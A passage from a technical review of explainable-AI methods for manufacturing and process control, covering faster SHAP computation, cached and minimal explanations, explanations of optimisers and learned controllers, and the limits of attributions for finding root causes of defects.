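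An explainer is trained for one version of one model. If engineers retrain the model after changing the material or the mould, they need to retrain the explainer too. Until they do, it will keep producing plausible attributions for a model the line no longer uses. The explainer's inputs are also fixed, so adding a sensor means retraining it. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction on inputs for networks that predict physical fields, such as the temperature across a surface, from measurements at varying points. Its explainer worked on both 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids without retraining. This would not help with an ordinary table of machine settings, where each column has its own meaning.

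A trained explainer can also be much worse for some inputs than its average accuracy suggests. On a production line, these may well be the defective parts, because the training data contains few of them. *Selective Explanations* (2024) proposes a partial solution, a method that predicts which inputs will get a poor explanation, runs the model additional times for those, and combines the results with the explainer's first estimate. This improved the worst explanations in tests on language models and tabular data, but the additional runs mean that unusual parts take the longest to explain.

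### Faster algorithms for tree models

TreeSHAP is hard to speed up with a GPU because a GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time, while TreeSHAP branches differently in every tree. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) solves this by splitting each tree into separate paths from the root to a leaf. A part's attributions are the sum of the contributions from all the paths, so the GPU can process the paths independently. The program merges repeated splits on the same input and packs short paths together to keep all 32 threads in use.

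For medium and large models, one GPU explained 10,000 rows 13 to 19 times faster than 40 CPU cores. Small models gained little or nothing, because starting the GPU took more time than the faster calculation saved. With a model of 100 trees up to eight levels deep, the CPU was faster for batches of fewer than about 180 rows. A moulding machine that makes a part every ten seconds would take half an hour to make 180 parts. The GPU is therefore useful for explaining last month's production, but it would delay the explanation of a single part.

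The gain is larger for interaction values between pairs of inputs. In the most extreme case, the GPU reduced the time for 200 rows from six hours to one minute. Part of this speedup came from a better algorithm, which skips inputs that do not appear on a path.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) changed the calculation itself, using another way of writing the Shapley value. In this form, the Shapley value is an input's average effect when each of the other inputs is present with probability *p*, averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. In the moulding example, packing time adds 4 units alone and 8 when melt temperature has also changed, so its average effect is 4 + 4*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, this rises from 4 to 8 and averages 6, the Shapley value.

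For a decision tree, the effect is a polynomial in *p*, and a standard technique, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, can average a polynomial exactly from a few well-chosen points. Eight points are enough for an exact average when no path uses more than 16 different inputs. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points also reached the limit of the computer's precision for deeper trees. The program does the same eight calculations everywhere, which suits modern processors.

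On 12 test models, this was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than the earlier GPU program on a GPU. The developers of XGBoost have merged the processor version into their library, where it replaces the old algorithm without changing how users call it. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to some other types of model and lets the user set an acceptable error in advance. The program then calculates how many points will keep every attribution within that error, apart from rounding. In a medical problem with almost 400,000 inputs, allowing an error of one millionth reduced the time from about five minutes to 0.36 seconds.

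These methods lose almost no accuracy, but a factory would often gain little from them. Explaining one record took 3.3 milliseconds with Tolay's XGBoost model, so a method ten times faster would save about three milliseconds of a ten-second cycle.

Wettenstein and colleagues note that the version of TreeSHAP that needs no background rows can explain two trees differently even when they always make the same predictions. Using explicit background rows avoids this but takes longer. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents a method that greatly reduces that time for large batches. It explained three million rows against five million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, or 16 seconds on a GPU, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. An engineer could use it to compare a month's parts with the plant's whole production history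 instead of a sample of 100.

### Reusing stored explanations

Parts from the same machine are often nearly identical, so their explanations may be too. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, describe a system that stores explanations on a nearby server and looks for a match before computing a new one. It converts each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, in which similar inputs lie close together. It returns a stored explanation if:

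- the embeddings are close enough;
- the model makes the same prediction for both inputs;
- the stored explanation comes from the current version of the model, or passes a quick check;
- the stored explanation had a high enough fidelity score, which measures how well it reproduces the model's output.

If nothing matches, the system computes a new explanation and picks a method that suits the hardware and the deadline.

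Roy and Singh tested the system on manufacturing inspection, self-driving cars and patient monitoring. Average latency was 42 milliseconds, 38 percent lower than the 68 milliseconds of a similar system that computed every explanation on a nearby server. Average fidelity was 0.923, slightly below the 0.945 of explanations computed from scratch in the cloud.

The manufacturing test involved 150 devices, 127,000 data points and eight types of defect. The system found a stored explanation for 74.2 percent of requests, and latency averaged 38 milliseconds. Roy and Singh do not name the factory or the product. They also report that latency "decreased" to 51 milliseconds without the quick check, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 milliseconds they give for the complete system, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

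The average also combines quick lookups with much slower calculations. Roy and Singh estimate that a lookup on a nearby server takes 5 to 10 milliseconds. If it takes 10, the remaining quarter of requests in the factory test must have averaged nearly 120 milliseconds. A part that resembles nothing in the store always needs the slow calculation, and it may be the part that most needs explaining. The store also starts empty and takes two to four hours to fill with common cases, a large part of a shift.

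More seriously, a stored explanation can be wrong for the new part. Suppose a camera photographs two plastic housings, one with a short scratch near the left edge and the other with a short scratch near the right. The images differ in only a few pixels, and the model classifies both housings as scratched. The system could return the first housing's heat map for the second, and the inspector would look at the wrong edge.

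Roy and Singh state that a stored explanation must be faithful for the new input, but while the model stays the same, their lookup procedure checks only the score that the explanation received for the original part. The quick check, which compares the explanation with the model's output on 15 altered copies of the new input, runs only if the model has changed since the system stored the explanation. In tests with a model update every six hours, it detected 95.5 percent of the explanations that were no longer valid. Running it on every lookup would add 15 model runs, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that a new LIME or SHAP explanation needs, and should catch many of the mismatches between similar-looking parts.

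Reuse is completely safe only when all the inputs are identical, as they are for Muaz and colleagues' model between changes of settings.

### Finding a minimal set of reasons

Another approach is to drop attributions and find which input values were enough to guarantee the prediction. Suppose a model flags a part whenever packing pressure is below 300 bar and melt temperature is below 220 °C. For a part made at 280 bar and 210 °C with 12 seconds of cooling, the pressure and temperature guarantee the flag whatever the cooling time. These two values form a minimal explanation because neither is enough alone.

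Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, tested VoTE-XAI, a program that finds such sets for tree models. It starts with all the input values and removes them one at a time, checking after each removal whether the remaining values still guarantee the prediction for every possible value of the removed inputs. If they don't, it puts that input back. The program checks whole ranges of values at once, so it does not need to try each combination.

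One study compared VoTE-XAI with TreeSHAP on XGBoost models that detect attacks on mobile networks. It timed both methods on 3,600 alarms, using a laptop processor, and counted the listed inputs on a set of 268 alarms.

| Network data | Inputs | Time for a minimal explanation | Time for TreeSHAP | Inputs in a minimal explanation | Inputs with a positive SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General traffic | 92 | 2 ms | 32 ms | 6–15 | 20–25 |
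| Signalling messages | 478 | 1.7 ms | 34 ms | 27–41 | 59–90 |
| Session control | 83 | 1 ms | 30 ms | 4–6 | 16–20 |

The minimal explanations were about 16 to 30 times faster, but the software probably accounts for part of the difference, since Tolay explained a larger XGBoost model with TreeSHAP in about a tenth of the time. The comparison of length also favours the minimal explanations, because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every input with a positive SHAP value, however small, whereas an operator's screen would usually show only the top few.

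A minimal explanation does not show how much each input mattered, or whether raising or lowering it would help. There may also be several minimal explanations for the same prediction. Suppose the model flags a part if either the pressure or the temperature is too low, and both are. Each is a sufficient reason on its own, so the program would report only the one it happened to keep, and an operator who corrected only that setting would find the next part flagged again. An attribution would normally give credit to both.

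Computing all the minimal explanations solves this but takes much longer. Individual alarms took 0.6 to 1.8 seconds on the session data and 0.5 to 9 seconds on the general traffic. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani sampled eight alarms of each attack type, and with 478 inputs the calculation took about 17 hours per type on average.

The two methods often emphasised different inputs. Some inputs appeared in more than 80 percent of the minimal explanations but had SHAP values close to zero. Both results can be correct, although Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani treat the difference as a weakness of SHAP. An input may have had almost no effect on a particular prediction and still be necessary for the guarantee, because a different value, perhaps one that never occurs, would have changed the outcome. The SHAP attribution is more useful to an operator who wants to know what was unusual about a part.

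### Explaining only the flagged parts

The simplest way to reduce computing is to explain the model's predictions for fewer parts. Suppose a machine makes 360 parts an hour and each explanation takes 20 seconds. Explaining every part would take 7,200 seconds of computing per hour, twice what one computer can provide. If the model flags 2 percent of the parts, about seven an hour, explaining only those takes 144 seconds, or 4 percent of the computer's time.

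A run of defects can still create a queue. If ten parts in a row are flagged, the tenth arrives 90 seconds after the first, but the computer does not finish explaining it until 200 seconds after the first arrived, so the operator waits 110 seconds for that explanation. When consecutive parts have the same fault, it would make more sense to explain the first and then skip to the latest.

The 2 percent figure is also optimistic for a factory that sets its alarm threshold low to avoid missing defects. In the test by Greif and colleagues, the threshold with the lowest cost flagged about 10 percent of the parts. At that rate, the same machine would need about 750 seconds of computing an hour. One computer could still handle this, but 70 percent of the explanations would be for false alarms. These might help operators dismiss the alarms quickly, or lead them to ignore the screen.

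The main loss from explaining only alarms is that nobody receives an explanation for a defect the model misses. In the water plant, the network failed to detect 7 of the 28 attacks in the test data, so an explanation program that waited for an alarm would have explained none of those seven. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also left out missed attacks, on the grounds that an operator can't act on an attack they never notice. That is true during the shift, but a laboratory test or a customer complaint may reveal a defect weeks later, and an engineer will then want to know why the model passed the part.

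Explaining only flagged parts also leaves engineers without a record of how the model behaves during normal production. They might miss a gradual change, such as the model relying more on a sensor that is starting to fail. Explaining a small random sample of unflagged parts would fill much of this gap. In the invented example, a 1 percent sample would add about 70 seconds of computing time per hour.

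EU law does not appear to require an explanation for every decision about a part. The AI Act's transparency requirement for high-risk systems concerns their design and instructions. The Act also entitles people to an explanation, on request, of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but rejecting a moulded part is not such a decision. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires some software-based safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions, but does not require them to explain each one as it happens. Other countries and regulated products may have stricter rules.

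The model's result for a part can also be explained later if the factory keeps the part's inputs, the model version used and the background data. Even with 690 inputs per part, a machine running all day at 360 cycles an hour would produce only about 24 megabytes of input data. An engineer investigating a complaint could then run KernelSHAP with as many coalitions as necessary, because a few minutes of computing would no longer matter.

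## How can a controller or optimiser be explained?

An attribution for a quality prediction only has to explain how a model turned its inputs into a number. A controller's action, such as lowering the pressure, also depends on production targets, the machine's limits and what is likely to happen next. Each action changes the controller's later readings, so explaining a single action may leave out most of its consequences.

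*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25 °C. It is 22 °C inside, but strong sunshine is forecast, and without cooling the temperature would reach 28 °C three time steps later, so the controller starts cooling immediately. An attribution limited to current readings would miss the reason, because none of them is out of range.

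Explaining an action is also different from explaining its result. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a self-driving car that turns right at a junction because a road sign points that way. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the distance the car travels, because the road to the left is equally long. Similarly, an attribution may correctly show why a controller raised the pressure without showing how the higher pressure will affect the product.

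### Recommending settings for a grinding machine

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains a program that recommends the pressure and roll speed for a high-pressure grinding roll, a machine that crushes ore between two rolls turning in opposite directions. Operators check the recommendations before applying them. Half of the team works at the engineering company Weir.

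The program has 22 inputs. Twenty describe the ore by the percentage that passes through each of 20 sieve sizes. The other two are production targets, one for throughput and one for fineness, which is the particle size that 80 percent of the product falls below. A physics-based model predicts throughput and fineness for any pair of settings, and the optimiser looks for the pair with the smallest loss:

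L = w₁ (predicted throughput − target)² + w₂ (predicted fineness − target)²

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the relative importance of the two targets. When the ore or the targets change, so do the best settings, and the operator may want to know which change was responsible. KernelSHAP can be used to find out by mixing old and new inputs, but each mixture requires solving a new optimisation problem. Darm and colleagues reduced this computation by calculating how sensitive the best settings are to each input.

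### From the optimality condition to an attribution

Let *p* stand for the settings, *s* for the inputs and targets, and *p*\* for the best settings. At the optimum, no small change in the settings reduces the loss, so its gradient with respect to *p* is zero:

∇ₚL(p\*(s), s) = 0

This must remain true as *s* changes and *p*\* moves with it. Differentiating both sides with respect to *s* gives

H × ∂p\*/∂s + ∂²L/∂p∂s = 0

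where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the settings. If *H* has an inverse, the sensitivity of the best settings is

∂p\*/∂s = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂p∂s

Implicit differentiation calculates how sensitive an optimal solution is to each input, without solving the optimisation problem again for each one.

A simpler, invented machine has an output of *s* × *p* tonnes per hour, where *p* is the pressure in bar and *s* measures how easily the ore breaks. For a target *t*, the loss is (*sp* − *t*)² and the best pressure is *t*/*s*. Here *H* is 2*s*² and the mixed derivative for the target is −2*s*, so the sensitivity of the best pressure to the target is 2*s*/(2*s*²) = 1/*s*. The same method gives a sensitivity to *s* of −*t*/*s*².

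Suppose the target falls from 240 to 200 tonnes per hour, while *s* falls from 2 to 1.6 because the ore is tougher. The best pressure rises from 120 to 125 bar. The sensitivities at the starting point give −20 bar for the lower target and +24 bar for the tougher ore. These add up to 4 bar instead of the actual 5 because the sensitivities change as the target and *s* change.

Integrated gradients, described earlier, corrects this by averaging the sensitivity to each input along a straight line from the old inputs to the new ones, then multiplying that average by the change in the input. Three evenly spaced points give −22.3 bar for the target and +27.3 bar for the ore, which add up to the full 5 bar. The program needs the best settings at each point sampled, but a few points are enough if the sensitivities change smoothly.

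Darm and colleagues call their method GradientSHAP, although it uses only one reference. They compared it with KernelSHAP on 72 pairs of operating points. Correlations exceeded 0.99 for single-number inputs, with one exception involving the product target. Average attributions for the 20 ore sizes were also nearly identical.

### A fortyfold or a fivefold gain

| Method | Samples or points on the line | Average time |
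|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 10 | 20.5 s |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 38.1 s |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 362.9 s |
| Implicit differentiation | 2 | 7.7 s |
| Implicit differentiation | 3 | 8.0 s |
| Implicit differentiation | 5 | 8.6 s |

Darm and colleagues report that the new method is more than 40 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples. But KernelSHAP was already fairly stable in their tests with 100 samples, which took 38.1 seconds, and the new method is about five times faster than that.

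Most of the remaining time did not depend on the number of points, since going from two points to five added only 0.9 seconds. Darm and colleagues attribute this fixed time to compiling the code that calculates *H*. A program that stayed running and reused the compiled code might be much faster, but they do not report testing one.

The timings also exclude the last step, in which the language model GPT-5 turns the attributions into text. In the greenhouse study, Naagarajan and colleagues measured average writing times of 2.0 to 7.2 seconds for several older language models. If GPT-5 took about as long, the operator would get the grinding-roll explanation after 10 to 15 seconds.

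### From 125 to 122 bar

In Darm and colleagues' example, which uses values altered for confidentiality, the throughput target fell from 280 to 270 tonnes per hour. The fineness target rose from 1,450 to 1,460 micrometres, allowing a slightly coarser product, and the incoming ore was also coarser. The optimiser recommended lowering the pressure from 125 to 122 bar and the roll speed from 88 to 87 percent of its maximum.

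According to the generated text, the coarser product target reduced the pressure by about 3.5 bar, the coarser ore raised it by about 0.5 bar, and the lower throughput target slowed the rolls. An operator can check this reasoning and might notice, for instance, that someone has entered the wrong target. The text also described the changes as "stable", which attributions cannot establish.

Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback on the explanations. The three experts found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but skipped the detailed breakdowns to look for the recommendation. Raw SHAP values confused a reviewer who did not know the method. The experts preferred rounded numbers and percentages of the machine's range. Darm and colleagues therefore removed the raw values and put a one-sentence summary first. They did not test whether operators made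 better decisions with the explanations.

If the physics-based model incorrectly predicts how the ore breaks, the optimiser may recommend the wrong pressure, and the method will still explain that recommendation faithfully.

### When a limit determines the answer

The derivation works only if the best settings lie away from the machine's limits. Suppose the invented machine cannot go above 122 bar, but the loss would be lowest at 125 bar. The optimiser then recommends 122 bar, where the gradient is not zero, so the formula does not apply. Raising the target slightly would leave the recommendation at 122 bar, so the operator mainly needs to know that the pressure has reached its limit. Darm and colleagues used only scenarios without active limits and left the others for future work.

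This is a serious restriction, because industrial optimisers often run a plant at its limits on purpose. Many refineries and chemical plants use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller predicts how the process will respond and chooses the cheapest moves that keep it within its limits. The controller applies the first move, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Often a separate optimiser first calculates economic targets by linear programming, a method for problems with linear costs and limits. The solution lies at a corner where several limits meet, and a small disturbance can shift it to another corner.

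Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, note that staff often have to search large tables to find out why an LP-MPC optimiser is cutting the feed rate. Operators who cannot understand its behaviour may switch off the whole controller.

Their method starts from shadow prices. A limit's shadow price is how much the optimal cost would change if the limit were one unit looser. The optimiser already calculates these prices, and Siang and O'Connor split each one among the quantities that the controller is still free to adjust. The formula is

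λᵀ = cᵀ G⁻¹

where λ contains the shadow prices and *c* the costs of moving the free quantities. *G* describes how much each free quantity affects each measurement that is at its limit. Every term in the matrix product is one quantity's contribution to one shadow price.

In their numerical example, the controller can adjust two quantities, A and B, and two measurements, X and Y, are at their limits. Loosening X's limit by one unit would save 56.22 cost units, because moving A would save 81.37 and the accompanying move in B would add 25.14. Loosening Y's limit by one unit would save 1.95, with A contributing slightly more than B. The two savings are not directly comparable, because X may move only 0.7 units either way and Y may move 27, so one unit is a much larger change for X.

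The method also pairs each limit with one adjustable quantity, so that a screen can show, for example, that A is holding X at its limit. A contributes most to both limits here, but B is almost as effective for Y, so the algorithm pairs A with X and B with Y.

Siang and O'Connor applied the method to 200 days of records from an industrial controller with 30 adjustable quantities and 63 measurements, and calculated the pairings for every minute. One adjustable quantity held the same measurement at its upper limit 99.4 percent of the time. Another was stuck at its own lower limit for more than half the period, which gave engineers something specific to investigate.

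The pairings simplify what the optimiser does, since several quantities usually move together. They can also change when costs change, even if the optimal settings stay the same. Siang and O'Connor acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for deciding which pairings are correct. They judged the pairings by whether they made engineering sense.

### Explaining an action by its forecast

Shadow prices show which limits matter but may not explain to an operator why the controller's forecast reaches them. Naagarajan and colleagues test whether a limit was a reason for an action by solving the control problem again without that limit. They conclude that it was if the best action changes and the new forecast breaks the limit. They combine this test with a diagram of physical relationships and patterns in past data, and use a language model to write the explanation.

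In one simulated case, the controller turned the heating up to 70 percent at 07:45, although the greenhouse was at 21.9 °C. It forecast that by 10:30 the temperature would be 20.2 °C with heating but 17.5 °C without it, below the 18 °C comfort limit. An operator can compare these figures with the weather outside and may notice if the forecast is wrong.

The team compared generated explanations with reference answers written by people, using an automatic score from 0 to 1. In the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478, compared with 0.311 for LIME and 0.304 for SHAP. After the team adjusted the thresholds for detecting active limits, the method scored 0.89 for a building's heating and cooling and 0.88 for a chemical process. Seven experts gave more modest ratings, averaging 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, and disagreed considerably with one another.

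The most worrying errors concerned the future, which the method was designed to explain. It sometimes presented a preventive action as a reaction to current conditions. Naagarajan and colleagues report that the rate of this error reached 45 percent in the greenhouse, but do not clearly state which cases they counted.

Another approach is to train a model to imitate the controller and then explain the imitation. *ExAMPC* (Allamaa, Patrinos and Son, 2025) does this with SHAP for predictive controllers in self-driving and racing cars. The attributions describe the imitation, so they can mislead an engineer wherever it behaves differently from the controller.

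### A learned controller for compressed air

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulation, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The resulting policy, often a neural network, turns the current readings into an action without solving an explicit optimisation problem.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the compressed-air system of a tool factory. The system has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. The policy receives the pressure, the compressors' current levels and a forecast of air demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and sets the compressors' output. The reward penalises energy costs, pressure above a reference value and excessive switching.

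The team built the simulation using about two weeks of factory data recorded every five seconds. In a simulated replay of one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4 percent less energy than the factory's existing controller and kept the pressure below the 8-bar limit.

SHAP ranked pressure as the most important input in all the versions tested, and the first forecast value usually came second. SHAP can therefore attribute a controller's decisions to expected future conditions if the forecast is one of the controller's inputs. Low pressure and higher forecast demand increased the compressors' output, while high pressure reduced it.

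The team also calculated attributions over time. When they varied demand and held pressure constant, the forecast dominated. Its attribution was positive as demand rose and negative when demand was low. When they varied pressure and held demand constant, pressure's attribution stayed positive throughout, and pressure mattered most while it was rising or falling. This is hard to reconcile with the team's other analyses, in which high pressure had a negative attribution.

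These tests show how the policy responds to a sequence of inputs, but they leave out the effect of its actions on later inputs. In a real system, increasing the compressors' output would raise the pressure and so change the next attribution. The results also cover only the compressors' total output, so an input that increased one compressor and reduced another by the same amount would appear to have no effect.

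### What the attributions show about safety

The attributions can help engineers find an implausible policy. For a policy trained for only five rounds, SHAP ranked one compressor's current level above pressure and forecast demand. An engineer who saw this ranking would have good reason not to install the policy.

A plausible ranking is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe. It shows that the policy responds to pressure, but not that the response is always strong or fast enough to keep the pressure within its limits. Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values for 120 randomly chosen states, a sample that could easily miss a rare combination of high demand and a failed compressor. The published reward formula has no penalty for low pressure, so it does not explain how the policy learned to avoid low pressure. The team says the attributions support use in safety-critical plants, but calls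 for more research on rare situations first.

The attributions also leave out the policy's performance, which a safety case needs to explain. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Shapley values calculated from a policy show only how inputs contribute to its decisions. Explaining an outcome requires hiding an input from the policy at one moment, letting the policy act normally afterwards and estimating how the long-term result changes.

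This takes far more computation, because each combination of hidden inputs can lead to a different future. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce the computation by training neural networks to estimate the results for many states and combinations at once, much as FastSHAP does for predictions. The networks can continue learning as the policy changes, but their results are not exact.

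An operator may find a simulated comparison easier to understand. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated system of four connected water tanks in which a learned controller adjusts two pumps. After a change of set point, the water level in one tank first moved in the wrong direction. The team simulated the opposite pump action, which helped that tank at first but worsened the same problem in another and made control poorer overall. An attribution for the pump voltage would not have shown this trade-off. The comparison requires a good simulation of the plant, which many factories lack.

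### Could an operator see the explanation before the action takes effect?

| System | Who applies the action | Time between decisions | Time to explain | Readable in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinding roll | Operator | Not reported | 7.7 s, plus writing the text | Yes |
| Linear-programming optimiser | Controller | 1 minute | Not reported | Probably |
| Greenhouse | Controller | 15 minutes | 0.7–1.4 s | Yes, if the controller waits |
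| Compressed air | Controller | 5 s | Not reported | No |

The grinding roll is the easiest case because nothing changes until the operator accepts the recommendation. Even a 15-second explanation can arrive in time, although a busy operator may be tempted to accept the recommendation before a slow explanation appears.

Naagarajan and colleagues report that each greenhouse explanation took 0.7 to 1.4 seconds in total, but in a separate test the language model they used for the text took 3.4 seconds on average. Either time is negligible compared with 15 minutes. The controller could display its planned action and wait a minute for an objection. Even without the pause, the operator could usually step in before the temperature changed much.

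Siang and O'Connor's method requires inverting a matrix with at most 30 rows for the controller they studied, which should take an ordinary computer only milliseconds. The operator would then have most of a minute before the next calculation. By then the controller may already have begun moving the plant towards its new targets, so the explanation would be most useful for deciding whether to let it continue.

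If reading an explanation takes five seconds, as assumed earlier for the moulding machine, a compressed-air controller will already have made its next decision, so faster attribution would not solve the problem. Engineers could instead examine the policy before installing it, and operators could receive a summary when the controller's behaviour changes, such as when it starts another compressor. Protection against excessive pressure would have to work automatically.

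## Does an attribution point to the real cause of a defect?

An explanation that arrives in time can still lead an operator to the wrong part of the machine, either because it misrepresents what the model used or because the model relies on a symptom of the defect. Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model using only the model and its data, but to test whether it identifies the cause, they need evidence about the machine, usually from changing something and measuring the result.

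*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction between attributions that reflect the model's calculation and those that reflect relationships in the data. The two differ when inputs are correlated, as they are in most plants, and neither identifies causes.

### How correlated sensors share credit

Suppose a moulding machine has two thermometers, A and B, in the same melt, and they always give the same reading. Cooling time, C, varies independently. On a simplified scale, all three are 0 for an average part and 1 for the part being explained. Three developers each train a model to predict a part's extra weight, in units of 0.01 grams, and get different formulas. The table gives the attributions when the program replaces absent inputs with the average part's values.

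| Model | Thermometer A | Thermometer B | Cooling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + 4C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3A + 3B + 4C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 13A − 7B + 4C | 13 | −7 | 4 |

All three models predict 10 for this part. They also agree on every other part the machine has made, because A always equals B, so no accuracy test on production data can distinguish them. But although each attribution is faithful to its model, an operator would see thermometer A ranked first with one model and cooling time ranked first with another. With the last model, the two thermometers would seem to affect the weight in opposite directions.

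The program could instead fill in absent inputs with values that fit the known ones. If thermometer A reads 1, it infers that B also reads 1. All three models then get attributions of 3, 3 and 4. Either thermometer alone accounts for the full temperature effect of 6, so whichever the program adds first gets all of it. Each comes first in half of the orders. These attributions describe the data better but, as with FastSHAP's default version, they don't show which thermometer the model depends on. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on the application. Their two examples, from credit risk and biology, favoured different methods.

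In both cases, a quantity measured by several sensors can drop in the ranking. Melt temperature accounts for 6 of the 10 units in the example, yet cooling time ranks first whenever the thermometers share the credit. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this as dilution. An input adds little once a correlated one has supplied the same information, while a less important input with no correlated input keeps all its credit. Treating the thermometers as one input solves the problem here, because the pair then gets 6 with every model, but someone has to know that the two sensors measure the same thing.

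Correlation between sensors can also make an attribution point to the wrong one, even when the fault is large. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) examines pairs of statistically dependent sensors in which only the second gives abnormal readings. In some cases, the probability that a test based on Shapley values picked the healthy sensor approached one as the abnormality grew. A simpler test, which used a single fixed term of the Shapley calculation, kept that probability reasonably small.

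### Combinations that no machine could produce

To calculate the attributions of 13 and −7 in the example, the program has to run the model on conditions that never occur: a melt in which thermometer A is hot and thermometer B is at its average. No part in the training data was made under those conditions, so the data don't constrain the model's prediction for them. The same problem arises when a program combines a closed valve from a background row with a current reading of full flow through that valve.

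Replacing a device's whole recording, as ShaTS does, avoids sudden jumps within one signal. Devices can still be mismatched, because the valve and flow meter recordings may come from different moments. Filling in values that fit the known inputs prevents this mismatch, but the program must estimate how all the inputs depend on one another, which is difficult with hundreds of sensors and few faulty parts.

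*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that several versions of the Shapley value exist for the same prediction, so an engineer comparing attributions from two suppliers should ask how each program fills in absent inputs.

### How a controller moves the evidence

A feedback controller can remove signs of a fault from the measurement an engineer would check first. The usual test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables and 20 built-in disturbances. Its reactor normally runs at 120.4 °C with the cooling-water valve about 41 percent open.

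Suppose the cooling water arrives warmer than usual. The reactor heats up, and the controller opens the valve to, say, 46 percent, which brings the temperature back to 120.4 °C. A fault detector that reads the plant now receives a normal temperature and an unusual valve position. If the background data comes from normal operation, the temperature gets an attribution of zero and the deviation is attributed to the valve. But the valve is working properly, and an operator who closed it would overheat the reactor. The plant has no sensor for the temperature of the incoming cooling water, so no attribution method could rank the real cause.

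Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural network that classifies the plant's disturbances. They averaged the attributions over the first 100 readings after each disturbance began. When the temperature of the incoming cooling water varied at random, the network recognised the fault with 99 percent accuracy. Both methods attributed this prediction mostly to the reactor temperature and the cooling valve, although SHAP ranked the temperature first and integrated gradients ranked the valve first. When the plant lost its supply of one reactant, both methods pointed to the valve that controls that supply. These attributions would direct an engineer to the right area of the plant, but not to the fault itself.

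The methods' results differed more when the composition of a feed stream varied. Integrated gradients gave most weight to the reactor's cooling-water outlet temperature and cooling valve, while SHAP gave most weight to the compressor's power use and the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator. All four are consequences of the change in composition. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because its top variables had moved further from normal. That is weak evidence, since controllers hold some variables steady, including ones close to the fault.

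A symptom is easy to mistake for a cause, even when the cause is known. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) reports that SHAP identified the reactor temperature as the "true root-cause" feature of the same cooling-water disturbance. But the disturbance is in the water, and the reactor temperature only responds to it.

Some faults are hard to see in any single variable. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, simulated ten runs each of normal operation, a severe loss of feed and warmer cooling water. They added a small test signal to one of the plant's set points and recorded how three variables responded. During the feed loss, the reactor pressure and cooling valve responses stayed within their normal ranges. Analysing all three responses together clearly separated the feed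 loss from normal operation.

The same analysis did not distinguish the warmer cooling water from normal operation. Lippi and colleagues regard this as correct, because the controller had compensated and the way the plant responded had not changed. An operator might still want to know about the warmer water, since a valve that is further open leaves less cooling capacity in reserve. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) warns that a controller can hide a gradual deterioration until the system is close to instability.

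### Do causal methods solve the problem?

Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, tried to add causal information to SHAP attributions. They used SHAP to select the most influential variables in the Tennessee Eastman process, then applied five algorithms that infer a cause-and-effect diagram from data. They report that the diagrams agree strikingly with SHAP. Part of that agreement was guaranteed, because the diagrams could include only variables that SHAP had selected. The diagrams also contain no loops, whereas a controlled plant has feedback, such as a valve that is adjusted in response to the temperature and then changes it. A diagram without loops can represent this feedback only by treating each variable at each moment as a separate item.

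Causal methods can also do worse than simpler ones. In one case in *Root-KGD* (2024), a blockage at a separator's inlet should have shown up in the pressure difference across a particular valve. A traditional calculation of each variable's contribution to the alarm ranked that pressure difference first. Granger causality, which tests whether one variable's past helps predict another, picked two wrong variables. Transfer entropy, a related measure of information flow, picked another wrong one.

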